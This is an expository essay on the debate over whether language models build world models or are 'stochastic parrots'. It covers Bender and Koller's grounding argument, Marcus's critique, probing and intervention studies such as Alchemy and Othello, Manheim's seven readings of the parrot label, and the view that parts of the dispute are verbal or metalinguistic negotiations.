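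In the May post, she concedes that a model trained on images together with text may meet the 2020 definition of understanding, in a very thin way. The 2020 paper is consistent with this. In it, Bender and Koller imagined a system trained on English text and a large collection of photographs, with nothing to connect the two. Asked how many dogs in a picture are jumping, the system could not link "dogs" to anything in the photograph. Captions would supply some of the missing connection, and Bender and Koller accept that a system could learn meaning from such data to the extent that the data represent what speakers intend.

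Bender's argument therefore depends on how a system was trained. On her view, a text-only system could answer every question about dogs without understanding the word, while a clumsier one trained on captioned photographs might understand it a little. This position is consistent, but it applies less to present-day chatbots, many of which learn from images as well as text. Bender and Koller also exempted systems that receive further training on reading-comprehension questions, because that material specifies how pieces of text relate in meaning. It isn't obvious whether the human rankings used to train chatbots exempt them too.

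Bender is less precise in interviews. El Español's *Emily Bender, experta en IA* (2026) quotes her as saying that the mind readers imagine behind the text does not exist. Someone could accept this and still wonder whether a language model has a model of the world.

### Marcus's argument from failure

Marcus's scepticism is easier to test. When Gurnee and Tegmark reported in 2023 that they had found representations of space and time in Llama-2, Marcus wrote that he had little doubt about their results but sharply disagreed with their conclusion, because "correlations aren't causal, semantic models". In his view, what people write correlates with how the world is, so a system that learns the patterns in text will often be right about the world. But he thinks correlations are fragile, and that a system relying on them will go wrong when a question is new.

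Marcus borrows a sarcastic comparison from Kambhampati. The number of web pages that Google Search finds for a phrase may correlate with some physical fact, but nobody serious thinks that Google Search has a model of physics, and it would be foolish to guide a household robot by counting search results. Marcus wants a model that people can use for other purposes, such as navigation or robotics, and question in ways nobody planned for. In their 2019 book *Rebooting AI*, he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis argued that AI is unlikely ever to be trustworthy without explicit models of this kind.

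Chess is his clearest example. He grants that GPT can sometimes play a decent game by drawing on the many games in its training data. But it regularly made illegal moves that no modestly competent human would make, and he concluded that it hadn't modelled the rules well enough to follow them. He conjectured that ChatGPT wouldn't give reliable answers if you stopped a game after 37 moves and asked how many white bishops were left, or what had happened to a pawn taken a few moves earlier. He also didn't think that finding correlates of location inside a network showed that it had abstracted what a map is. To show that, he thought, it would have to do something like read a newly invented fantasy map and work out whether a traveller must cross one kingdom to reach another.

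These observations could all count against Marcus. He was writing about the ChatGPT of 2023, and language models have improved enormously since then, so we can't infer much about current systems from his conjecture or his list of errors until someone repeats the tests on them. He also leaves open how often a system has to be right to be reliable. Without a figure, a believer and a sceptic could disagree about whether a system that gets 95 answers out of 100 right is reliable. And if the chatbot ran a chess program to count the bishops, Marcus could reasonably say that the program had the model, not the chatbot.

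The mistakes alone don't establish Marcus's explanation of them. He describes an assistant on LinkedIn that used OpenAI's technology and made plausible errors about a reporter's career, apparently including an interview with the YouTube star MrBeast that never took place. Marcus says the assistant had no internal model of what she had done. That may be true, but a person who understands what a career is can also get a stranger's career wrong. A mistake might mean that the system has no model, that its model is incomplete, or that it has a model and didn't use it. To tell these apart, researchers would have to look inside the network or find a pattern in the mistakes.

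Marcus allows that a network playing chess may represent the state of the game in some sense, but he denies that this gives it a model it can use flexibly. A probe that located every piece on the board therefore wouldn't refute him, but a long run of correct answers to strange questions about the position would, provided the network had computed them itself.

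## The case that language models build a model of the world

Researchers who think language models have world models accept that language models learn by predicting text. People wrote that text, mostly to describe a world that has some order, so these researchers argue that a system that tracks the order should predict the text better than one that doesn't.

Andreas opens his talk with a story that Marcus and Davis had already used. Janet and Penny go to a store to buy Jack a present, and Janet says she will get him a top. Penny tells her not to, because Jack already has one. In 2020, GPT-3 continued Penny's speech with "He will get a top", and then had Janet offer to get Jack a top. The continuation stays on the subject and gives the next line to the right person, but nobody keeping track of what Jack owned would write it. By 2024, newer models had stopped making this mistake, though Andreas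 said it wasn't hard to find similar ones.

### From predicting text to tracking the world

Andreas treats writing as a process with a hidden part. The world is in some state, it changes according to the rules of physics and social life, and a writer describes some of the changes. If x is the text so far, y is a possible continuation and s is a possible state of the world, then

P(y | x) = Σₛ P(s | x) · P(y | s, x)

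One can predict y by working out which states fit the text so far and what a writer would probably say next in each. After Penny speaks, the states in which Jack has a top are by far the most probable, and in those states Janet probably won't buy him another. Andreas thinks this is a good way to generate text and may be the only really reliable one. Mitchell's *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* quotes the popular version of the argument from Sutskever, who calls text "a projection of the world" and says that a network learns a compressed, usable representation of the world behind the text.

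But the equation holds whatever a network does, so a network could compute or approximate the left side without computing any of the terms on the right. The argument therefore shows that tracking the world would help with prediction, but leaves open whether any network has learned to do it.

In *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?*, Chalmers (2023), like Millière and Buckner, objects to inferring what a network does from what its training rewards. He compares training to evolution, which selects only for fitness but has produced sight and flight because they are good ways to be fit. A robust model of the New York subway would likewise help a lot in predicting what people say about the subway. Chalmers concludes that good enough prediction over a broad enough range of text ought to lead to robust world models, but that whether current systems have them is an empirical question. He thought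 at the time that there was some evidence that they did, though their models often seemed fragile. Gomes and Shyam (2024), in *On eavesdropping octopuses and stochastic parrots*, agree, but say explicitly that this implies nothing positive about current systems.

The comparison with evolution is a weaker reason to believe that a particular model does track the world. Eyes are useful, but bacteria thrive without them, and training might likewise produce something simpler than a world model. Most of the words in the story about Jack can be predicted from grammar, topic and whose turn it is to speak. Training adds up the penalty over all the tokens, so a network can improve for a long time before it has to keep track of who owns the top. The Gradient's *AGI Is Not Multimodal* argues that language models are more likely to be learning "bags of heuristics" than a model of the world. But once a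 network has made the easy improvements, a larger share of its remaining errors will concern things like who owns the top. Tracking the world should therefore help more as models get better, which is one reason not to judge current models by GPT-3.

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, by the philosophers Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), describes a 2024 experiment by Shai and colleagues that comes close to testing the equation itself. Shai and colleagues trained transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, only on the symbols produced by processes with hidden states. The networks' activations came to encode the probability of each hidden state given the symbols so far, which is the term P(s | x). They also carried information about symbols further ahead than the next one. So a network can learn to track a hidden process from its visible effects alone, at least when the process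 is artificial and has only a few rules.

### Beakers and locked doors

The early evidence from real language models comes from *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021), which Li, Nye and Andreas presented as an empirical response to arguments like Bender and Koller's. (This is Belinda Li; Kenneth Li led the Othello study.) They studied BART and T5, two fairly small models from around 2019, using two kinds of text about changing situations.

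In the first, Alchemy, each text lists the contents of some beakers ("the first beaker has 2 green") and then gives instructions, written by people, to drain, pour or mix them. The model has to predict the next instruction. The text never states what the beakers contain afterwards, but working this out would help the model predict, because nobody asks to drain an empty beaker. The second, TextWorld, consists of transcripts of text adventure games in which a player opens chests and unlocks doors.

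The researchers trained the models further on these texts, froze them, and fitted a linear probe. To label a statement such as "the second beaker has 3 red" true or false, the probe combined the model's encoding of that statement with its activations for the words that first described the second beaker. In TextWorld, the probe used every mention of the object and could also label a statement "unknown", since the player may not have looked everywhere. On new stories, the researchers counted how often the probe labeled every fact about an object correctly, and how often it did so for the whole situation.

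| Source of the answers | Alchemy, objects (%) | Alchemy, whole situations (%) | TextWorld, objects (%) | TextWorld, whole situations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, with further training on these texts | 75.5 | 14.3 | 96.9 | 53.8 |
| T5, with general training only | 74.1 | 4.3 | 94.3 | 38.9 |
| Network with random weights | 64.9 | 0.4 | 74.5 | 11.3 |
| Guess that nothing has changed | 62.7 | 0.0 | 74.1 | 9.7 |
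| Guess the most common final state | 32.4 | 0.0 | 81.8 | 1.8 |

The scores for objects need to be compared with a high baseline. In Alchemy, assuming that nothing has changed gets 62.7 per cent of the beakers right, and a probe on a network with random weights does slightly better. The difference is clearer in the scores for whole situations, 14.3 per cent against less than 1 per cent, but the probe still got at least one beaker wrong in about six situations out of seven. The second row is good evidence for the argument from prediction. T5 was never trained on the beaker texts, yet the probe could recover the state of most beakers from its activations, whereas a network trained only on those texts reached just 62.8 per cent.

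Li and colleagues also tested whether the models used this information by altering their activations. They wrote two stories with the same starting beakers. Someone drains the first beaker in one story and the second beaker in the other. In the activations from the first story, they replaced the part for the second beaker with the corresponding part from the second story. No text had produced this combination, but if the activations represent the beakers' states, the model should now act as though both are empty. T5's next instruction was consistent with two empty beakers 75.4 per cent of the time, compared with 37.9 and 29.1 per cent with the unaltered activations from the two stories. For BART the figure was 57.7 per cent, compared with 20.4 and 16.1.

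The transplant moves everything in those activations, including whatever the probe doesn't read, so a less impressive explanation is possible. When someone at his talk asked what the probe was detecting, Andreas said the model might be collecting, for each object, what the text has said about it and what that implies. He thought this was probably true. On that account, T5 keeps something like a note on each beaker, and the transplant moved a note that read "drained". "You pick up the key" doesn't mention the chest the key was in, so a system that infers the chest is now empty has still done more than record which words occurred together. But someone who expected a miniature laboratory inside the network might reasonably not count a set of notes as a world model.

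Li and colleagues acknowledged that even in the best case they could recover the complete situation only 53.8 per cent of the time, in tasks that most people would find very simple. They couldn't tell whether errors in the models' writing came from errors in the represented state. They also said that their situations, with only a handful of objects, were much simpler than Bender and Koller's coconut catapult. Millière and Buckner, in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), call the study "tentative evidence" of an approximate representation, which seems right.

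Later work has overtaken the experiment on BART and T5. *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) returned to Alchemy and added descriptions of the true state to the training text. This significantly improved the model's predictions of both the state and the text, so training on the instructions alone had evidently left something unlearned. The Othello network then replaced the beakers as the standard example, because probes could read the state of the board from its activations with an error rate of only 1.7 per cent. By 2025, researchers were tracing chains of intermediate steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. Goldstein and Levinstein report that when it composed poetry, it activated features for rhyming words before writing the line that led up to them. BART and T5 also differ from most current chatbots in that they read a whole passage in both directions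 before writing. The activations for a beaker in the first line could therefore reflect an instruction several lines later, whereas a model that reads only from left to right has to keep that information somewhere else.

### How much of a model the argument supports

Andreas's scale, from look-up table through map and orrery to simulator, makes it easier to say what such results are evidence for. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg write in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* that their definition makes precise the idea of a "map-type" model. A probe that reads the contents of beakers also finds a map in this sense, a record of how things stand at one moment. T5's map goes a little beyond a printed one because it changes as the instructions come in. But nobody tested whether T5 could work out what the beakers would contain if draining worked differently, as a simulator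 could.

The argument from prediction also supports some levels of the scale better than others. Many sentences about the subway depend on which station comes after which, and a map is enough to predict those. Fewer depend on how a delay spreads from one line to another, and very few on what would happen if a tunnel flooded. If training favors whatever helps most often, it favors the map. It might still favor a simulator if one takes less room in the network than the separate maps it could replace. That depends on the subject and the network, so we can't settle it with the general argument.

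Goldstein and Levinstein use one of the more demanding definitions of a world model. It must represent how the world operates, including its objects, their properties and the causal relations between them. They doubt that the Othello results are enough to show such a model, because the rules of Othello work much like a grammar that allows some moves and forbids others.

### Goldstein and Levinstein's case

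Their main claim is less demanding. They argue that a language model's activations represent the world, in the sense that they can be true or false of it. Philosophers disagree about what representation requires, so Goldstein and Levinstein collect conditions from several theories and argue that language models meet all of them:

1. Internal states carry information about the world.
2. Those states help cause the system's behaviour.
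3. The system reasons with them in ways that resemble ordinary human reasoning.
4. Their structure mirrors the structure of what they represent.
5. Some process of selection produced them because of what they do.

Probes provide evidence for the first condition and interventions for the second. Training provides the selection, since it keeps the weights that reduce prediction error. For structure, Goldstein and Levinstein cite Patel and Pavlick (2022), who showed GPT-3 grids of zeros containing a single 1, with a few examples naming the direction of the 1. After seeing only northerly and easterly examples, GPT-3 could also answer correctly for south and west. It also handled rotated grids, where it couldn't just repeat the usual association between a position and a word. This suggests that it had learned how the directions relate to one another and needed only a few examples to connect them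 to the grid. The third condition is the hardest to assess. Goldstein and Levinstein admit that there may be no fact about how closely a system has to approximate human reasoning, and they allow that a robot vacuum cleaner meets some of the conditions to some degree.

They then answer three objections. The first, the grounding objection, is that a system that has only received text can't represent what the text is about. They reply that cats cause people to write about cats, and this text causes activations in the model, so a causal chain runs from cats to the activations. That removes an obstacle, but such a chain also runs from cats to a printed encyclopedia, so whether the activations represent cats depends mostly on the other conditions. They also suggest that a capable enough system could form hypotheses about whatever produced its text, as scientists did about microscopic things. They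 concede that there is little direct evidence of language models doing this, although they count the study by Shai and colleagues in its favour. A sceptic could answer that scientists already had concepts from ordinary experience with which to frame their hypotheses. Gomes and Shyam would reply that human knowledge mostly builds on earlier knowledge, without direct contact with its objects. But people who learn from books can already read, and the dispute is about how a system could learn to read in the first place.

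Goldstein and Levinstein's other point about grounding is that many current models also process images. This matters in practice, but it doesn't refute Bender's argument about text, since she accepts that images change the case. Overall, Goldstein and Levinstein show that the grounding argument doesn't prove that language models can't represent the world. They say they have no strong judgement about the octopus thought experiment.

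The second objection is parroting, which they interpret as the claim that language models don't represent the world because they are trained only to predict words. They reply, much as Chalmers does, that representing the world could be a means of predicting words. This answers the objection as they interpret it. They also say that the objection would count against people, who learn from patterns too. That doesn't answer Bender's version, which is about learning from form alone, something people have never had to do. They add that language models have abilities nobody explicitly trained them for, such as picking up a new task from a few examples. A sceptic can accept this and call it a very good way of continuing a pattern. Their best answer is the evidence from inside the networks, because it bears directly on whether the networks contain a model of the world.

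The third objection is that language models memorize answers and extend them to new questions with shallow shortcuts. Goldstein and Levinstein cite an experiment by Nanda and colleagues (2023) on a small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. At first it got every sum in its training data right but did badly on others. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it did well on the others too. The researchers found that it had stopped relying on memory and learned a general method, which was to add by moving round a circle.

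This is an excellent answer to the claim about memorization, though it comes from a network that only did addition. It answers the claim about shortcuts poorly, because shortcuts can also succeed on new cases. "Match the verb to the nearest noun", for example, works on plenty of sentences that nobody has written before. Goldstein and Levinstein write that language models "do not simply use shallow heuristics", but the same article reports evidence that the Othello network chooses its moves with thousands of separate rules. They also mention negative results about city maps. In a discussion of how to weigh such results, which they added to *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* after the preprint (Goldstein and Levinstein 2024), they suggest that the representations may be present but extremely complex and dependent on context. That may be right, but it makes the claim that representations exist much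 harder to refute, and it gives up some of the reliability that made world models seem important.

### Which denials they contest

The parrots passage contains three denials, about intent, the world and the reader's mind. All these authors concentrate on the denial about the world. Chalmers argues that nothing about training makes it true, and the others offer evidence that it is false, at least for some simple worlds and some meanings of "model".

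Defenders of world models mostly don't dispute the claim that language models lack intent. Goldstein and Levinstein think it is an open question whether language models have beliefs, desires and intentions, even though coding agents now make plans and carry them out over many steps. They note that users set the agents' goals, that an agent often starts each session with no memory of the last, and that small changes in wording can alter what a model does. Andreas (2022) comes closest to challenging the claim in *Language Models as Agent Models*. He argues that a language model can infer and represent properties of whoever is likely to have produced a text, and so models intentional communication "in a specific, narrow sense". But a detective can work out a thief's plans without sharing them, and a model that represents a writer's intentions needn't have any of its own. This evidence also concerns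 the writer of the text so far, not the reader of what comes next, so it doesn't directly bear on whether language models represent the reader's state of mind.

Li and colleagues claim to have found "models of meaning". They mean that the model's activations approximately encode which situations are compatible with a text, a notion of meaning they take from linguistics. Bender and Koller's notion also requires a connection to what a speaker intends, which no experiment on beakers tests. Goldstein and Levinstein set aside whether a chatbot's sentences mean anything. They point out that someone with a normal mind could recite French sentences by sound without knowing any French, and that it would still be a question whether the sentences meant anything when that person said them.

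## The case that the two sides mean different things by the same words

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models represent the world, while Bender is mainly concerned with whether the models mean anything by what they write, so both could be right. Several authors have noticed mismatches like this and think much of the dispute, though not all of it, comes from people using the same words differently.

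Li and colleagues, who were members of the Othello team, reported heated conversations with no clear subject, which they blame on the informal use of key terms. Some researchers use "world model" for a whole network trained to predict what an environment will do next, whereas Li and colleagues use it for something inside a network. A network could therefore be a world model in the first sense without containing one in the second. Researchers also disagree about how accurate a network's representation has to be. The beaker study treated results well above chance as sufficient evidence of a model, which Li and colleagues find reasonable, but someone with a stricter standard could accept the same results and conclude that there was no model.

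They think "understands" is worse. They write that asking whether a network understands its input is "a recipe for (ironically) misunderstandings", and they would rather ask whether it builds a world model in a sense that experiments can test. But they also think the heated debates really are about how these systems work.

### Seven claims under one label

"Stochastic parrot" may have even more meanings than "world model". In *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, a post on the forum LessWrong, David Manheim (2026) distinguishes at least seven claims that people make with the phrase, and judges how each stood at first and how it stands now.

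| Reading | What it claims | At first | Now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markovian | Language models are Markov chains over tokens, with fixed statistics for which token follows which | Never alive | Dead |
| Optimization-artifact | Their apparent competence is brittle pattern-matching | Wounded | Ill or dead |
| Unreasoning | They have the wrong kind of internal process for reasoning | Alive | Ill or dead |
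| Frozen | They can't genuinely update their beliefs | Alive | Dead |
| Teleological | They have no genuine goals | Alive | Ill |
| Social normative | They can't be accountable for what they say or take part in the social practice of giving reasons | Alive | Caged and unkillable |
| Spiritual | They lack some ingredient that computation can't supply | Immortal but incorporeal | Unkillable |

Someone could accept one of these claims and reject the others. A system might reason perfectly, for instance, and still have no social standing to make a promise. Yet people who hold different claims among the seven can all say "it's just a stochastic parrot" and think they agree. Manheim calls this a conflationary alliance, a term he borrows from Andrew Critch. Its members would give different advice about AI and would change their minds on different evidence. He adds that when evidence refutes a critic's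 claim on one reading, the critic can shift to another reading without acknowledging it, though not necessarily on purpose.

The journalist Jesse Singal admired the post because people who disagree with it can now say which version they dispute (Singal 2026, *Here's An Example Of How To Make A Debate Less Stupid*). Some of the post's verdicts are open to dispute.

A Markov chain is a process whose next step depends only on its present state. Manheim says that language models aren't Markov chains, because they learn rich internal representations. But if a model can read at most a fixed number of tokens, we can treat everything it can currently read as its state. The probabilities for the next token depend only on that state, so the model is a Markov chain by the mathematical definition, whatever it represents inside. Manheim's evidence refutes a narrower claim, that the model only stores how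 often tokens have followed one another. Two people could therefore agree entirely about how a language model works and still disagree about whether it is a Markov chain, because they use the term differently.

Something similar happens with the frozen reading. A language model's weights don't change during a conversation, but it can use new information in the text it receives. Manheim counts this as updating, and he reports that some critics call it a mere simulation of updating. If he and the critics expect the model to behave the same way after someone tells it something new, they are arguing about the word "updating". He also mentions newer methods that do change the weights, which would meet these critics' own standard for updating.

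More seriously, the list has no entry for grounding. A commenter on Manheim's post noticed this and pointed to the catapult and bear examples in Bender and Koller's paper. Manheim discusses that paper in a footnote, but it contains the argument that Bender herself calls the nearest thing to a hypothesis behind the parrot label. The list therefore omits the best candidate for what she means by the label.

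The same commenter distinguishes holding these views as a theory from holding them as a definition. Before language models, linguists could reasonably theorize that only speakers who share a social world understand language, and evidence about machines can overturn that theory. But if someone defines language use so that no machine could ever qualify, no evidence about machines would matter. The commenter suspects that sceptics have increasingly moved from the theory to the definition.

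Even the people who wrote the parrots paper no longer use "stochastic parrot" in the same way. Manheim reports that Margaret Mitchell, one of its authors (not the Melanie Mitchell who writes about world models), now says that "AI systems" don't count as stochastic parrots. Another comment on the post quotes one of the paper's authors, who explains that language models draw on learned representations to "parrot smaller spans of text" that are probable continuations. Someone who thinks language models have world models could accept all of that, since a learned representation might be a representation of the world.

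*Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) argues that even very advanced language models still resemble parrots in not being bound by truth. But it also argues that people should stop thinking of models trained to reason as mere parrots, because these models have learned reasoning as a behaviour by imitating successful reasoners and then refining the process. The two claims are consistent, so whether these models count as stochastic parrots on the paper's account depends on which respect is meant.

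### Understanding as a useful description

Van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models*, make a more radical proposal about "understanding". They complain that critics deny "real" understanding to language models without explaining what it is. Their example is John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment cited by Bender and Koller in which someone who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers questions in Chinese by following rules. To people outside, the room seems to understand Chinese, although nothing in it does. Van Dijk and colleagues suggest replacing this person with someone who knows Chinese. If the answers stay the same, nobody outside can tell the difference, and people are always in that position with other minds.

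They conclude that we credit others with understanding because doing so is useful. If a woman runs towards a bus stop, we suppose that she wants to catch the bus, and we can then predict, without knowing anything about her neurons, that she may wave to the driver. Saying that a chatbot "knows" one thing or "confuses" two others can be useful in the same way. Such language would be less useful for a Mars rover, since physics is a better guide to landing one. On this view, whether to speak of understanding depends on how useful it is in practice, not on whether understanding is an actual property of the system.

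Different communities can then reasonably speak differently. A user may say that the chatbot misunderstood her, while a scientist may avoid the word "misunderstood" because it fits badly with theories that link mental states to the brain. Van Dijk and colleagues would see no need to decide which of them is right about the chatbot.

Their point about hidden minds is weaker for language models than for people, because researchers can look inside a network and alter its activations. Van Dijk and colleagues don't object to such research, but they treat it as a different level of explanation. The levels are closely connected, though. Saying that the woman wants to catch the bus is useful because it predicts what she will do next. A description of a chatbot that predicted well only until the conversation became unusual would be less useful, and how soon it failed would depend on what the network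 was doing.

### Three systems in a corridor

An invented example separates the question about words from the question about facts. A counter starts at the left end of a corridor of four squares. Each turn it moves one square left or right, without leaving the corridor. A system receives the moves so far, such as "right, right, left", and has to name the legal next moves. Only "right" is legal at the left end, only "left" is legal at the right end, and both are legal on the two middle squares.

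For lengths of one to six moves, there are 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and 13 legal sequences, or 32 in total, and each ends on one of four squares. If the limit were twenty moves, there would be 28,655 sequences but still only four squares.

Suppose that three systems play this game:

- System A keeps an accurate record of the counter's square in its activations but never consults it. It looks up the sequence of moves in a table of all 32 and gives the answer it finds there.
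- System B works out its answers from its record of the square, but it loses track of the counter after six moves.
- System C also works out its answers from its record, and it keeps track of the counter for any number of moves.

All three answer every question about the 32 sequences correctly, so those questions can't tell them apart. A probe can't do it either, because it would find the counter's square in all three. But an intervention would separate A from the others. After "right, right", the counter is on the third square, where both moves are legal. If a researcher changes the record to say that it is on the fourth square, B and C will answer "left" only, while A will still answer "left or right". A sequence of seven moves then separates B from C. (A has no entry for it at all.)

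| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A probe can read the counter's square, up to six moves | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Changing the record can change the answer | No | Yes | Yes |
| Reliably correct after more than six moves | No | No | Yes |

Ann, Ben and Carla know all of this, so they agree on how each system works and on every answer it will give. Ann says that all three systems have a world model, because each contains a record of where the counter is. Ben says that A doesn't have one, because its record makes no difference to what it does. Carla says that only C has one, because a real model of the corridor wouldn't stop working after six moves. If they gave up the term "world model", they would have nothing to disagree about, so by Chalmers's method their dispute is verbal.

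Now someone shows them a network that has learned the game from examples and asks which of the three systems it is like. Ann thinks it is like A, and Carla thinks it is like C. They can't settle this by defining "world model". They disagree about a fact, because they expect different results when a researcher changes the record and different answers after the seventh move.

The network might use both methods. Li and colleagues suggest that many networks may combine a world model with assorted heuristics. A network might look up common sequences and use the counter's position for rare ones, or the other way round. Ann and Carla would then have to ask which method it uses in which cases, which would also be a question of fact.

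The dispute in the example is easy to diagnose because everybody knows how A, B and C work. People who argue about real language models know far less about how those models work. When one person says that a model "has a world model" and another disagrees, they may be using the term differently, guessing differently about how the model works, or both.

### Three senses and who accepts them

Chalmers's subscripts help here, as they did with "freedom":

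- world model₁ = a probe can read the state of the world from the network's activations (decodability)
- world model₂ = the network's output depends on that readable state (causal use)
- world model₃ = the system answers correctly in altered or unfamiliar cases, as a correct model of the domain would (counterfactual competence)

System A has only a world model₁, B also has a world model₂, and C has all three. But a system could have a world model₃ without a world model₁ if it answered correctly for any number of moves while storing the counter's square in a form too scrambled for any simple probe to read.

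Nobody in the dispute uses these subscripts, so the positions labeled "inferred" in the next table are based on what people have said about related questions.

| | World model₁ (readable) | World model₂ (used) | World model₃ (correct in untrained cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bender | Could accept it, since she and Koller grant that BERT probably learned something about meaning (inferred) | Would have to deny it if "without any reference to meaning" is about what guides the text, but could accept it if the phrase is only about intent (inferred) | Predicted, with Koller, that a system trained only on form would fail a sensitive enough test (stated); could still deny that a system understands if it passed (inferred) |
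| Marcus | Accepts the findings about places and dates, but denies that they show a world model (stated) | Could accept it for chess, but would want more flexible use (inferred) | Denied it of the chatbots of 2023, and wants models that cope with new questions (stated) |
| Li and colleagues | Enough for their minimal definition, if the result isn't trivial (stated) | A further condition, for what they call a causal world model (stated) | Not required, and perfect accuracy wouldn't by itself show a world model (stated) |
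| Goldstein and Levinstein | One of the conditions for representing the world that they think language models meet (stated) | Another of those conditions (stated) | Would expect success in many new cases, since they deny that language models simply use shallow heuristics (inferred) |

None of the writers discussed here clearly denies that probes can read some facts about the world from a language model. Marcus can accept the same probe result as Li and colleagues and still disagree with them over whether to call what the probe found a world model, much as Ann and Ben differ over System A. His disagreement with Goldstein and Levinstein seems to be about more than a name, because he gave reasons to expect failures on new cases and they give reasons to expect successes. But that disagreement isn't precise until they say which system and cases they mean, and how often they expect the system to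 succeed.

Bender's view of world model₂ is the hardest entry to fill in because it depends on how one interprets the parrots passage. The method of elimination requires choosing one interpretation, even though a description or metaphor can leave several open. The table also has no column for communicative intent or grounding. Someone could believe a system has a world model in all three senses and still agree with Bender that it doesn't understand.

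### When people argue about a word on purpose

Ann, Ben and Carla's dispute looks like a waste of time once the facts are known. The philosophers Plunkett and Sundell argue in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms* (2013) that disputes like it can be worth having. In one of their examples, Oscar and Callie are cooking chili for a party. Both have tasted it and they agree about what it tastes like, but Oscar says it is spicy and Callie says it isn't spicy at all. Plunkett and Sundell suggest that the cooks set the threshold for "spicy" in different places, so each is saying something true. But each is also recommending a threshold, and those recommendations conflict. The label matters because cooks are less likely to add more spice to a dish they have agreed to call spicy.

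Plunkett and Sundell call this a metalinguistic negotiation. The speakers put forward conflicting views about how people should use a word by using it, without explicitly discussing it. In *Varieties of Metalinguistic Negotiation* (2023), they contrast this with a dispute about how people actually use a word. Suppose a visitor asks what counts as tall in some country, and her host points to a man at the party and says he is tall. If another guest objects, the host and guest may be disagreeing about local usage, which they could check by listening to how people there talk. Listening to other cooks wouldn't settle the dispute about the chili.

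People can negotiate over how to use a word even when what it describes isn't a matter of degree. Plunkett and Sundell discuss an argument on sports radio about whether Secretariat, a racehorse, belonged on a list of the greatest athletes of the twentieth century. Everyone knew which races he had won. Landrum, in *Non-Epistemic Disagreements*, uses the same case to show that people can apparently know everything relevant to a question and still disagree substantively. The callers may have differed over what sort of creature deserves that kind of recognition.

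Plunkett and Sundell also discuss Chalmers's example of torture. One speaker follows the United Nations definition, which covers severe physical or mental suffering inflicted to get information or to punish. Another follows a former practice of the US Justice Department, which required pain at the level of death, organ failure or permanent loss of a significant bodily function. Both can speak truly about waterboarding in their own sense of "torture", but each is also recommending a definition.

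"World model" and "stochastic parrot" could work like this too. Someone who says a language model has a world model may be recommending that we rely on it as we rely on other models, such as weather models, while someone who calls it a parrot may be recommending that we don't. This would explain why subscripts satisfy neither side, even when both accept the experiments.

Bender has reasons to care about the effects of the words used for language models. In a passage Manheim quotes, the parrots paper warned that fluent machine text is risky because readers take it to express the intent of people "who have accountability for what is said". Text from a language model may have no such person behind it. Words that make the model sound like a speaker encourage that mistake, while "parrot" discourages it. According to Manheim, Margaret Mitchell now defends the phrase "stochastic parrots" partly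 because it helps people resist treating AI as human.

Her opponents also think that the choice of words has consequences. SE Gyges, in *Polly Wants a Better Argument*, calls the parrot argument "Actively Harmful" as well as wrong. Van Dijk and colleagues worry that understating what language models learn could hinder research into how they work and leave the public with a simplistic picture of them. So both sides have practical reasons to want their own words to prevail, whether or not they understand each other.

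### Arguing about the stakes directly

One could reply that people can discuss trust and accountability without using the terms "world model" or "parrot". Suppose a hospital is thinking of using a language model to suggest doses of medicine. The staff can ask how often it makes mistakes with unusual patients, whether a doctor will check its suggestions, and who is responsible if a suggestion harms someone.

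The reply is convincing about accountability. System C tracks the counter perfectly, but that doesn't make it answerable for anything. A company could accept legal liability for every answer System A gives, even though A only looks them up in a table. Manheim makes a similar point about the social reading of "parrot". A system might reason flawlessly and still lack the standing of someone who gives reasons, and people partly decide whether to grant it that standing.

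Trust depends more on how the system works, since A and B can't be trusted with a seventh move. But the hospital would still do better to avoid the disputed term and tell staff which cases each system handles reliably. Staff who heard that a system like A "has a world model" might trust it too much, and they might ignore good advice from a system like C if they heard it was "just a parrot".

Plunkett and Sundell consider a related objection, that such disputes are about the underlying issue and not about the word. They give the example of Martha and George, who are arguing about whether Subarus are good cars because they have to decide which car to buy. The decision explains why they are arguing, but the argument is still about Subarus. Likewise, people may argue about "athlete" because they disagree about what horses deserve, but the immediate topic may still be how to use the word. This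 seems right, but it doesn't show that people have to settle the immediate topic to deal with the underlying issue. Martha and George could compare repair bills without using the phrase "good car".

Rast, in *Metalinguistic Value Disagreement*, agrees that some disputes about values are metalinguistic, but he thinks Plunkett and Sundell get the justification backwards when they say speakers negotiate the best use of a word on the basis of its existing social role. A similar worry applies to "world model". If the term makes customers trust a product, that explains why a company would want to use it, but it isn't a reason to believe the product deserves the term.

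The reply works less well for people who will never see the longer discussion. Most people who use a chatbot won't read a list of its failures, and a word in a headline may affect how far they trust it. Bender could therefore have good reason to keep arguing about words in public even if every researcher adopted subscripts. She would then be recommending "parrot" for its effects, and would need evidence, for instance, that people who hear the word check a chatbot's answers more carefully. Evidence about readers wouldn't show whether a particular network is more like A or C.

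The best choice of words may also depend on the audience. Plunkett and Sundell allow that the standards for choosing a word's meaning can differ between contexts. Researchers might agree to say in their papers that System B has a world model, but avoid the term when they advise the public. Bender could reasonably object that journalists read those papers and would repeat the term without the subscript.

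## If a world model is information that can be read out of the network

Suppose everyone agreed to call something a world model if a probe can read it from a network's activations. Ann would then win her argument with Ben and Carla, because Systems A, B and C all keep a record of the counter's square. Even this undemanding sense of the term needs some restrictions, because without them almost any network would have a world model of almost anything.

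### The formal definition

Li and colleagues start with a world W. An observation function α turns the state of the world into the network's input X, and the network turns the input into an output Y. They cut the network at some layer, so that f₁ computes the activations Z from the input and f₂ computes the output from the activations:

W → (α) → X → (f₁) → Z → (f₂) → Y

The activations contain a world model M if there is a function φ₁ from the world to M and a function g from the activations to M such that, at least approximately,

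φ₁(w) = g(f₁(α(w)))

for every state w of the world. In the corridor game, w is a game in progress, α writes down the moves, and M gives the number of the counter's square. One can find that number by looking at the corridor, which is φ₁. One can also write down the moves, run the network on them, and apply the probe g to its activations. The equation says that both routes lead to the same square.

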